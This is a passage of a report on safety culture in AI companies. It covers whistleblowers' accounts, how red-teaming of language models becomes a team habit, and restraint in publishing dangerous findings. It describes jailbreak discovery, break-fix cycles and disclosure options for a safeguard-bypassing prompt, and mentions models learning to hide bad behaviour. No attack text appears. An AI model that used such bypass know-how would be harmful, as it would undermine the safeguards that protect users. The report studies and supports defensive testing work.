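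Coxon also gave up equity by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of it would have vested. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future.

Support from peers comes up repeatedly, but usually after someone has already decided to act. Aschenbrenner showed his memo to colleagues before he went to the board. Hubinger and Marks posted only after Coxon had. Peers can also pressure people to conform. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, employees circulated a letter demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner said he felt pressure to sign and was one of the few who didn't. He thought the board probably should go, but objected that the letter didn't include a demand for an independent board to replace it. A petition with hundreds of names may therefore include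 people who signed mainly because their colleagues had.

Teams need a norm of raising concerns even if they hire people with strong convictions. The people in these cases spoke up despite what they expected to happen, so they needed such a norm least. A team lead should worry more about the colleague who noticed the same problem and would have mentioned it if doing so had seemed normal.

### How far to trust these accounts

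Few people leave and speak out, and a company's number of public critics is a poor measure of how it treats concerns. Suppose staff at one company raise 50 concerns in a year. Managers handle 45 well, but five people leave unhappy and three of them talk to reporters. At another company, managers handle only 10 of 50 concerns well, but a strict exit agreement keeps 39 of the other 40 people quiet. The second company has fewer public critics, though it handled only 20% of concerns well, compared with 90% at the first.

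Satisfied employees are no more neutral. Many own equity whose value could fall if they criticise the company, and they have to work with the people they would be criticising. Coxon pointed out that he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's valuation rose. He still held equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but he criticised both companies.

Critics can benefit as well. Kim is suing his former employer. Two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published a widely read essay on the future of AI, and Fortune (2025) reports that he later turned it into the investment strategy of a hedge fund. These benefits don't make their accounts false. Kokotajlo made a heavy sacrifice by refusing to sign, which is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can misjudge a company's motives.

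Opinions deserve less weight than descriptions of events. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI, which is hard to check. Aschenbrenner's claim that he received a warning for sending a memo to the board is much easier to check, at least for anyone with access to his personnel file.

Press reports can also introduce errors. The headline on Huamani's article says Coxon quit in alarm at what he had seen in three years at the lab, but he had spent only four months of those years at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. Collections of testimony need similar care. Two watchdog groups compiled *The OpenAI Files* from insiders' accounts, legal documents and media coverage to question the company's commitment to safety (Nolan, 2025). The same incident may appear in an interview, a news story and a collection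 like this, so readers need to avoid counting it more than once.

The accounts are most useful for showing what can go wrong and in what order. Kim says he went to his supervisors, Leike argued with his leaders, and Aschenbrenner tried colleagues and executives before the board. A journalist writing in Transformer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before going to the media. A company that hears about a concern from a reporter should first check who inside had already heard it.

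### What a penalty or its reversal teaches the rest

Gebru believed that Google had dismissed her partly to warn others not to speak up. Whether or not Google meant it as a warning, colleagues could easily take it that way. They seldom know enough to judge a disputed dismissal, so they have good reason to assume the worst. If they underestimate the risk of speaking up, they may lose their jobs, which is worse for them than staying silent unnecessarily.

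Penalties for speaking out can become widely known. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book criticizing the company, Meta enforced a clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book. Transformer describes her miming sealed lips on stage in London whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

A reversal can only partly correct such a lesson. OpenAI's change of policy removed a real threat, and the company told both current and former staff about it. But the change came after the story had appeared in the press, and OpenAI admitted in its apology that it was acting late. Google also apologized, but that did not bring Gebru back. People who remain may conclude that if they raise a concern, their company will eventually admit its mistake, but that they will probably have left by then.

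A manager can't reveal the details of a disputed dismissal, but if she says nothing, her team will be left to guess. She can tell the team which actions are still safe, such as sending a security concern to the board, and ask the executives who received such concerns to confirm this in writing. She can also ask a colleague who objected to an earlier decision, and is still on good terms with the company, whether they would describe what happened. The account will be more convincing if the colleague lost the argument, because the team will see that someone can be overruled and keep their job and standing.

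## Making red-teaming routine

Anyone who helps build a model can look for its failures, whereas few researchers will ever take a concern to the board. Red-teaming gives a team regular practice in delivering and hearing bad news, usually at little risk to the person who delivers it. A manager can tell from the records that people are red-teaming, but not whether they do it because the team expects it or only to complete a release form.

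### A team habit or a specialist service

In a team where red-teaming is a norm, researchers attack their own work without being asked, because they expect their colleagues to do the same and to think less of them if they don't. Colleagues are glad to hear about a flaw, even one in their own part of the system. If the flaw is serious, the team delays the release until someone has fixed it and tested the fix.

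A company can also get red-teaming as a service, from its own specialists or an outside firm. Microsoft set up an AI Red Team in 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain that this team only identifies risks, while product teams receive the resources to fix them. The red team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024.

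Specialists know more than developers about how systems fail, and they are less attached to the product. But 80 operations in under four years is only about 20 a year for the whole company. A single product team that adjusts its model every week makes about 50 changes a year, and no specialist will look at most of them. If the developers don't test these changes, probably nobody will. A sensible company will therefore use specialists for major releases and have developers routinely test everything else.

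A team that trains powerful models should test them before colleagues start using them, which may be months before any customer does. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

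### How fairness testing spread

There is little direct evidence of how red-teaming becomes a norm inside AI companies. The closest well-documented parallel is fairness testing, in which developers check whether a system produces systematically different results for different groups of people. Wesley Deng and colleagues traced its spread in their review of 161 studies, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*.

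In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were mostly improvising. Some developers found a bias by chance, and others began an informal check after a casual conversation at work. Some organisations told staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, but not to go looking for bias. Much of the wider work on responsible AI was voluntary too. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 of 26 practitioners did it outside their official job.

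Studies published after 2023 describe more established procedures. Fairness specialists had built their own testing pipelines, and many teams now considered bias while still deciding what problem a model should solve. One study found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisations helped them learn to use fairness toolkits.

This looks like a norm taking hold, but part of the change could be a selection effect. Companies had few fairness specialists in 2019, so researchers mostly interviewed people with other jobs. By 2024 they could interview specialists, who would describe more testing even if ordinary developers had changed nothing. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but that doesn't necessarily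 mean testing had changed.

The methods behind the 161 studies also limit what they can show. Some studies used more than one.

| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people as they work) | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

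Most of the evidence is therefore what practitioners told researchers about their work. It can show that testing and organisational support often appeared together, but not that the support caused the testing. Companies that already cared about fairness may have been more willing to pay for both.

More than 120 of the 161 papers found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the knowledge or training to do it well. In one study, participants tried to remove gender bias by deleting the column that recorded sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A red-teamer could make a similar mistake by running a public list of attacks and declaring the model safe because it refused 99% of them.

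Fairness testing is only a partial parallel to red-teaming. Fairness toolkits give developers defined measures to calculate, whereas a red-teamer often has to decide what would count as a failure. Deng and colleagues also note that most of the fairness studies concern older predictive systems, and call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The studies still suggest that a testing habit can spread within a few years, and that managers shouldn't take the habit as proof of competence.

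### How people learn to red-team

Many red-teamers are new to the work. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of attacks on language models. Six had about two years' experience, seven had one, and many had only a few months. Some became interested after seeing people on internet forums share how they had got round a chatbot's safeguards in conversation. One entered a red-teaming competition and later turned the work into larger research projects.

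They brought habits from their previous fields. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible inputs, an approach familiar from reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), and cared about how much of that space they covered and how often an attack worked. The other two, who had worked on language processing, treated it more like sorting text into acceptable and unacceptable. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single exchanges with a model, although participants thought good red-teaming should also cover longer conversations.

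A team can use these differences by having people from different backgrounds test together. It may also need to raise the prestige of testing. One participant with a background in machine learning disliked rewriting prompts because he felt it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". If a team's respected researchers share this view, newcomers will quickly learn to prefer other work. Fifteen participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so opinions in companies may differ.

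*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) describes people who attacked language models openly, often out of curiosity, before they had agreed on a name for what they were doing. Some called it prompt engineering or gaming, and individual participants suggested alchemy and spellcasting. Many were inspired by one another's examples and were careful to give credit. One person who had collected examples in a blog post was anxious that people might think he had invented them.

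A company can encourage the same exchange by keeping a library of past failures. Each entry could record the tester's name, what they noticed, how the team fixed it and whether the fix held. Including names shows newcomers that respected colleagues do this work and get credit for it. A company should restrict access to entries that could help someone cause harm.

**Writing playbooks.** Microsoft's red team describes every case in the same terms: the system, the person using it, the steps taken, the weakness and the resulting harm. The person may be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, a case that a tester trained in computer security could easily overlook.

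The team has also been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines give testers scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky answers, and a list of possible harms by severity. The examples should especially help beginners, who may not recognise a worrying answer as a finding. When neither the team nor an automated grader can judge an answer, such as one about medicine, the team asks an expert.

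A playbook also affects what people look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some never defined a harmful answer. The time available varied from 30 minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that nobody can interpret the results without seeing the instructions. A team should therefore file the instructions with the results. It could also leave the last hour of each session free for anything the playbook doesn't mention.

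**Working in pairs.** Newcomers still need practice alongside someone experienced if red-teaming depends on tacit knowledge, as Harry Collins found laser-building did. A mentor could take a model with a known flaw from the library, give a newcomer an afternoon to find it, and then explain where they would have looked and why. The newcomer can then join a real test as the junior member of a pair. These interviews and accounts don't compare ways of learning, so the case for pairing is based on analogy with other skilled work.

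Techniques can also spread between peers. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One had found a quicker way to produce test material, and his whole team adopted it after he proposed it. But the same interviews show that an organisation can teach testers to try less hard.

### What wears the habit down

Testers sometimes get too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models. GPT-4, an earlier model, had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests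 in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless". All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The number of days spent testing can be misleading, because automated tools let testers try far more in a day than they could by hand. Testing can also begin before a model is finished. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company has given outside testers early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards. Early access gives testers more time, but the finished model may behave differently, so someone still has to test it.

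A short testing period is most damaging when testers find flaws. Microsoft made its Phi-3 models safer through "break-fix" cycles, which are repeated rounds of attack and repair. Suppose each round takes two days of testing and three days of fixing. A team with six working weeks can complete six rounds, but a team with one week can complete only one and must release its fixes untested. If this happens before every release, researchers may reasonably conclude that looking hard for flaws in the final week only causes trouble.

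By November 2026 the dispute had moved from how long companies test to whether they would act on the results. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

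The sources are anonymous, and neither reply shows how the companies will treat the next bad result. A past delay gives staff better evidence of what a company will do than a promise to delay.

Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described testing that began only after developers had built the software. By then, fixing a serious flaw can require an expensive redesign. Testers of one weather-forecasting system found a flaw so basic that the defending team could not fix it, and furious managers ordered the testers to stop. In another project, the boss was hinting by the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win.

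The testers often lacked the status to resist. One government project had six junior people attacking the system and 17 senior engineers defending it. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The interviews come from one country and reflect the testers' side of each dispute, but a junior tester anywhere would find it hard to tell a senior engineer to start again.

A team can avoid some of these disputes by naming an owner for the findings before testing starts. The owner needs time to make repairs and enough authority to postpone the release. Microsoft's division between finding and fixing can work well if the product team has such a person, but without one, even excellent findings may lead to no changes.

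Red-teaming can harm the testers, who may spend days reading or looking at disturbing material. Microsoft's team recommends letting people step away when they need to and supporting their mental health, but most of the companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal psychological help. At one, men who felt uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Rotating such work would share the burden and stop the rest of the team from regarding it as somebody else's problem.

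Outside testers bring independence and fresh ideas. One of the Chinese interviewees thought internal red-teamers could become less creative because they know how their colleagues trained the model and look for flaws accordingly. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, although there are doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

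Companies also control much of outside testers' access to their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would not get to test the two companies' new ones. A team that relies on outsiders for testing loses its main check when their access ends. Developers also learn less from a report that arrives after they have moved on to another project than from watching their own model fail. Inviting one or two developers to sit with the outside testers would help with both problems.

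### Whether required testing creates the norm

A company could require red-teaming before every release. This would protect time for it, since nobody would have to justify testing to an impatient manager. The rule could also change what researchers expect of each other. In the two-researcher example at the start of this report, each person tests only if the other does, and a rule that applies to both makes it easier for each to believe that the other will.

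Outside rules can have a similar effect on whole companies. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often led companies to create policies, roles and budgets for responsible AI. Many European practitioners said they had become familiar with responsible AI issues, especially privacy, through the EU's data protection law.

However, the most relevant evidence on required testing is discouraging. A few studies in the review looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise, and testing remained largely improvised. Practitioners in other studies worried that a lack of time and staff was turning their work into a "check-the-box" exercise.

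The interviews in China show what such an exercise looks like. One expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A tester at a social media company said his team's discussions did not go beyond its assigned keywords. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out. These rules dealt largely with forbidden content, which is easy to list. A rule requiring testers to look for unfamiliar dangers would be harder to satisfy mechanically, but also harder to enforce.

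Legal scholars call the wider problem symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the procedures a rule requires without changing its underlying practices. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but make the related argument that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", which gives the appearance of protection without providing it.

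Both sides of this argument are probably right about different companies. A requirement ensures that people at least run the tests, and they may start to care about the results if they see testing prevent harm. If a serious finding has never changed a release, colleagues learn from one another only that everyone signs the form. In that case Marta, the researcher in the opening example who tests only because of that form, would carry on as before, and Paul, who follows the group, might become more like her. The fairness studies suggest that a requirement also needs trained people and enough time. No experiment has compared teams with and without a requirement, so this remains a judgement.

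Government checks raise the same question on a larger scale. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the order described participation as voluntary. That month OpenAI limited a new model to approved customers at the administration's request, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. A 30-day wait could give a company's own researchers more time to test. But they might also leave the testing to the government, whose examiners are looking for national security risks and may miss other problems.

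A company's internal rule should require evidence of decisions as well as tests. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators make organisations justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A team could do this on one page, listing what it attacked, what it found, who fixed each problem and which problems it chose to accept. A long template is less likely to help, because the data scientists in an earlier study readily skipped the parts that did not serve their immediate task.

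### Telling a habit from a formality

A manager can look for several signs. Most of them follow from problems that testers and practitioners have described, but nobody has tested the signs as a set.

| Where to look | Signs of a habit | Signs of a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first test | Early in the project, with more tests after each change | Just before the form is due |
| People who test | Those who built the model, including senior staff | Only interns, or contractors the developers never meet |
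| Content of the tests | New questions about what this model can do | The same list as last time |
| Treatment of findings | A named person fixes each one and somebody tests again | Findings stay in the report |
| Treatment of the finder | Colleagues ask how they found it | A manager asks whether they had to look there |
| Work that no rule covers | Someone tests it anyway | Nobody does |

The number of failures a team finds is a poor guide to how carefully it looked. A short list may come from a careful team that caught its problems early or a careless one that barely searched. To tell them apart, a manager can plant known flaws in test copies of a model, after warning the team that she sometimes does this. Suppose a proper search has a 70% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. If the manager plants five flaws, the chance of missing them all is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400.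 A team that finds none of them is almost certainly not searching properly, though the reason may be a lack of skill or time rather than carelessness.

A manager can learn the most about whether red-teaming is routine from work that no rule requires anyone to test, because people who test only to meet a requirement have no reason to test it. She could pick a few small changes from the past month, such as a new instruction for an internal chatbot, and ask whether anyone tried to break them. If nobody did, she should ask how much time people had rather than assume they didn't care. If someone did, she should ask what they found and whom they told.

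## Teaching restraint in publication

Some of what a red team finds could help an attacker, so the people who find it have to decide how much to publish. Restraint is hard to learn by watching, and it goes against most researchers' university training. Companies also keep research secret for profit, so a junior researcher who sees a colleague's paper go into internal review and not come out may not know whether it was held back for safety or for business reasons.

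### The choices a researcher faces

Suppose a researcher finds a string of text that makes several companies' chatbots ignore their safeguards. She has at least five options.

| Option | What she does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Releases the text, the method for finding it and her test results | Attackers can use it the same day |
| Delay | Gives the companies 90 days to fix the flaw, then publishes | Someone else may find it first |
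| Trim | Describes the flaw but leaves out the text and the method | Other researchers can't check her work, and skilled attackers may fill the gaps |
| Share with a few | Sends everything to the companies and some outside experts | Researchers without the right contacts get nothing |
| Withhold | Tells nobody outside her team | The companies don't fix the flaw |

Companies make similar choices about models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

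Delaying publication of a flaw helps only if defenders use the time and nobody else finds the flaw first. If rediscovery is equally likely in any month and takes 12 months on average, the chance that nobody rediscovers the flaw within three months is e^(−3/12), or about 78%. If rediscovery takes two months on average, the chance is about 22%. Researchers seldom know which average is closer to the truth, but they can ask how unusual their method was and how many other groups are working on the problem.

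Secrecy can also damage safety research. If a company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide bad behaviour, its competitors may be making the same mistake and need to know. Academics who study how models work internally often need the weights. Mistakes also last longer when few people can look for them. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, but a subtle speed-up may need experts to check it, even when it comes with a computer-checked proof. If a researcher releases neither, outsiders have to take her word for it.

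### Restraint among physicists and biologists

Scientists have sometimes taught each other restraint without any rule. In early 1939 physicists learned that uranium nuclei can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would build a bomb if it learned that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976) how Szilard and his friends tried to persuade colleagues to hold back their results. Enrico Fermi was sceptical but agreed to delay. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, and published anyway, after which the Americans published too.

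One group can undo every other group's restraint by publishing, even if it acts in good faith. Suppose five groups have the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A group can reduce the risk by consulting others who may have the same result before it decides.

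The physicists were better at withholding sensitive results in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. Gregory Breit organised a system in which journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee, and authors voluntarily held back the sensitive ones. The *Physical Review* printed some of these papers after the war with the dates it had received them, so the authors could still show they had been first. An AI company could copy this by keeping a dated record of withheld results and counting them in promotion decisions.

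At Szilard's urging, Fermi did not publish a measurement suggesting that graphite could work in a reactor, and this secrecy may have mattered. German physicists later got a misleading result from impure graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, which had many other problems.

Biologists took a different approach in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to pause certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Scientists seem to have widely observed the pause. It probably helped that few laboratories could do this work and that all of them stopped together, so no laboratory fell behind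 the others by complying.

The participants at Asilomar, which is often cited as a model for AI, restrained experiments rather than publications. They concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. A team lead can still use the meeting as an example of deciding early. A team that decides before an experiment what it will do with a dangerous result does not have to argue about it when the paper is finished and the authors want credit.

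### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers got a prominent example of their own in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper on how the model worked but released only a small version, explaining that people might use the full model to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

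Many researchers objected. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that academics could not check the results or study defences, while a well-funded attacker could build a similar model from the published description. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to reproduce the model and planned to publish his version. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he thought overriding another group's caution would set a bad precedent. He wrote about his reasons at length, so other people could learn from a rare public record of peers persuading a researcher to hold something back.

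By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. Critics could conclude that the danger had been imaginary, and supporters could conclude that the delay had given people time to prepare. Nobody knows what would have happened after an immediate release, so the episode can't settle that argument. But it showed researchers that a company could release a model in steps and publish its reasons for doing so.

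OpenAI's later decisions were harder to learn from. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size or training, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time. His candour was helpful, but a newcomer who had admired OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 could reasonably wonder whether that caution had been a first step towards ordinary trade secrecy.

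### Impact statements and checklists at conferences

Conferences tried to teach researchers to think about harm by making them write about it. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. Researchers did not have to withhold anything, but they are unlikely to hold back work if they can't describe how it might cause harm.

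Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". Opting out was most common in theory (25%) and least common in work on the social aspects of machine learning (1%). Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. In an earlier survey they cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement.

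A few authors put much more effort into their statements. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. Perhaps more researchers would write thoughtful statements if their teams included people with the time to do so.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements. Authors most often discussed efficiency (30%), followed by bias (24%) and robustness (21%). Only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as misinformation. About 21% suggested ways to use AI safely or effectively. Some authors argued that their method added too little to existing ones to make misuse more likely. That could be true of each paper even if the papers together made misuse much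 easier.

Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording of the statements that most authors had probably written them near the end of their projects. This was partly unavoidable, since NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were well advanced. But authors who first consider misuse the week before a deadline have few options left, and most of those would mean giving up a publication.

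In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. A later version, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, lists possible ways to reduce harm, such as limiting who can obtain a model or publishing defences together with attacks. These suggestions are useful for teaching because beginners can learn from them that there are options between releasing everything and publishing nothing.

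A checklist can change what authors disclose. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that used crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. In 2020, 12% of them disclosed what the workers earned. The 2021 NeurIPS checklist asked about payment and ethics review. Disclosure of payment rose sharply, but other disclosures did not increase significantly. Stating a wage is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous.

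Authors often put little effort into harder checklist questions. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. In the main part of the conference, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no", 44.9% of their explanations were poor, often because they were very short or missing. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

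Some of those authors may have been right that their work posed little risk, so the 53% doesn't measure carelessness. The contradictions and missing explanations are better evidence of carelessness. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that long checklists lead researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. If so, such checklists would be a poor way to introduce restraint.

### What authors do when a reviewer objects

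Conferences also let reviewers flag ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined whether these flags change research once the reviewer no longer has power over the paper. They used ICLR, another large AI conference, because it publishes all submissions and reviews. Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 of these and compared them with the originals.

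| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as new safety tests | 5 | 1% |

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. One author told the researchers that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers".

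Some flags may have been mistaken, which would have given authors good reason to ignore them. Nishi and colleagues could also have missed researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest form of restraint. Only three of the 25 authors they invited gave interviews. The flags covered many issues besides dangerous results, including consent and discrimination. Still, the dropped concessions are what one would expect from people who follow a rule only while someone can enforce it.

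The study's main recommendation is that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. A company could do the same with internal reviews. If a reviewer asks a team to remove a method from a paper, the next reviewer should see that request, even if the team has since changed the title and moved the method into a blog post.

### Review inside companies and institutes

Most AI companies require researchers to get permission before they publish. Reviewers can catch dangers that an author has missed, but they also protect the company's patents, products and reputation. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google over a paper made this widely known. Companies seldom have to tell outsiders which of these concerns led to a decision.

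In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about more layers of review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. A person close to the company said DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws and routinely published them under its disclosure policy.

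These accounts come from a few people, and researchers whose papers were delayed may be more willing to talk. But the reported reasons were mostly competitive. A junior researcher whose paper on model reasoning waits six months under such a rule learns about protecting a lead over competitors. If her manager tells her the embargo is for safety, she may distrust the next request that really is made for safety reasons.

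Nonprofit institutes have less to gain commercially from secrecy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default. It had no product to protect, so its safety reasons were easier to believe. Outsiders still could not judge the quality of the research or whether it was dangerous.

It can be impossible to separate safety motives from commercial ones when a company withholds research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it published safety research but generally did not publish work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. A company that cared only about profit might choose much the same policy, since it would keep its most valuable methods secret and gain a good reputation from publishing the rest.

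A company can make its publication reviews easier to learn from by having different people judge a paper's danger and its commercial value. Each reviewer would write a sentence explaining the decision, and the author would see both. An author who reads "safety: no objection; business: hold until the product launches" may be annoyed, but she will know the paper is being held for commercial reasons, not for safety.

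### Courses on dual-use research

The closest evidence on courses comes from the life sciences, where "dual-use" research means work that people could use for good or harm. Teachers in many countries have run seminars on it since the mid-2000s, but few have measured whether participants later handled risky papers differently.

Many life scientists are never taught restraint in publication. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed researchers at a prestigious US university who work directly with DNA or RNA. They invited 347 people in early 2022 and analysed 127 responses. They randomly assigned most participants to answer questions about one of three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of materials, or the release of information that could help someone cause harm.

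About 70% of respondents had received training on accidents, compared with 13% on misuse and 7% on information release. Most said their lab meetings never or almost never covered misuse or information release. Yet 93% of those asked about information release agreed, at least slightly, that considering it was unofficially their responsibility. Greene and colleagues also asked respondents how often a typical scientist in their field should consider this risk. Four of six faculty members considered it at least as often as they said a typical scientist should, but only four of 22 junior researchers and staff did.

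These groups are very small, and the university's labs mostly did low-risk work. However, the gap between what people endorse and what they do resembles the one Anderson and colleagues found for Merton's norms. If most members of a lab already feel responsible, an instructor may achieve more by showing them one another's anonymous answers than by arguing that they ought to care. Greene and colleagues recommended something similar but did not test it.

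Their results also support teaching restraint early. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the burden of dealing with information risks at 2.39 during study design, 2.64 during data collection and 3.29 during writing and publication. Most also thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks. If people are taught restraint only when the paper is ready, they therefore have to practice it at the stage when it is hardest.

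Awareness of misuse also depends on the field. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss project, scientists who worked with dangerous infectious agents said the subject of misuse came up repeatedly in their labs. People in other fields thought awareness was low, and graduate students said their courses had not covered misuse even when they covered research integrity. AI companies may have the same problem if the team testing for bioweapons risks talks about publication every week while the team improving training methods never does.

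*The Dual-Use Education Gap* reports a 2018 survey of 192 people from 74 universities in 29 countries. The researchers used the answers to design a new way of teaching about risks that do not involve dangerous germs, and tried it with student teams in iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition. These students had chosen to compete and were still in training, so even a good result would be weak evidence about experienced researchers with careers at stake.

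Some scientists restrain themselves without being told to. In a 2009 survey of US life scientists by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, about 15% of respondents said they had acted on dual-use worries, for example by dropping a project or not communicating a result. The survey relied on self-reports, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond.

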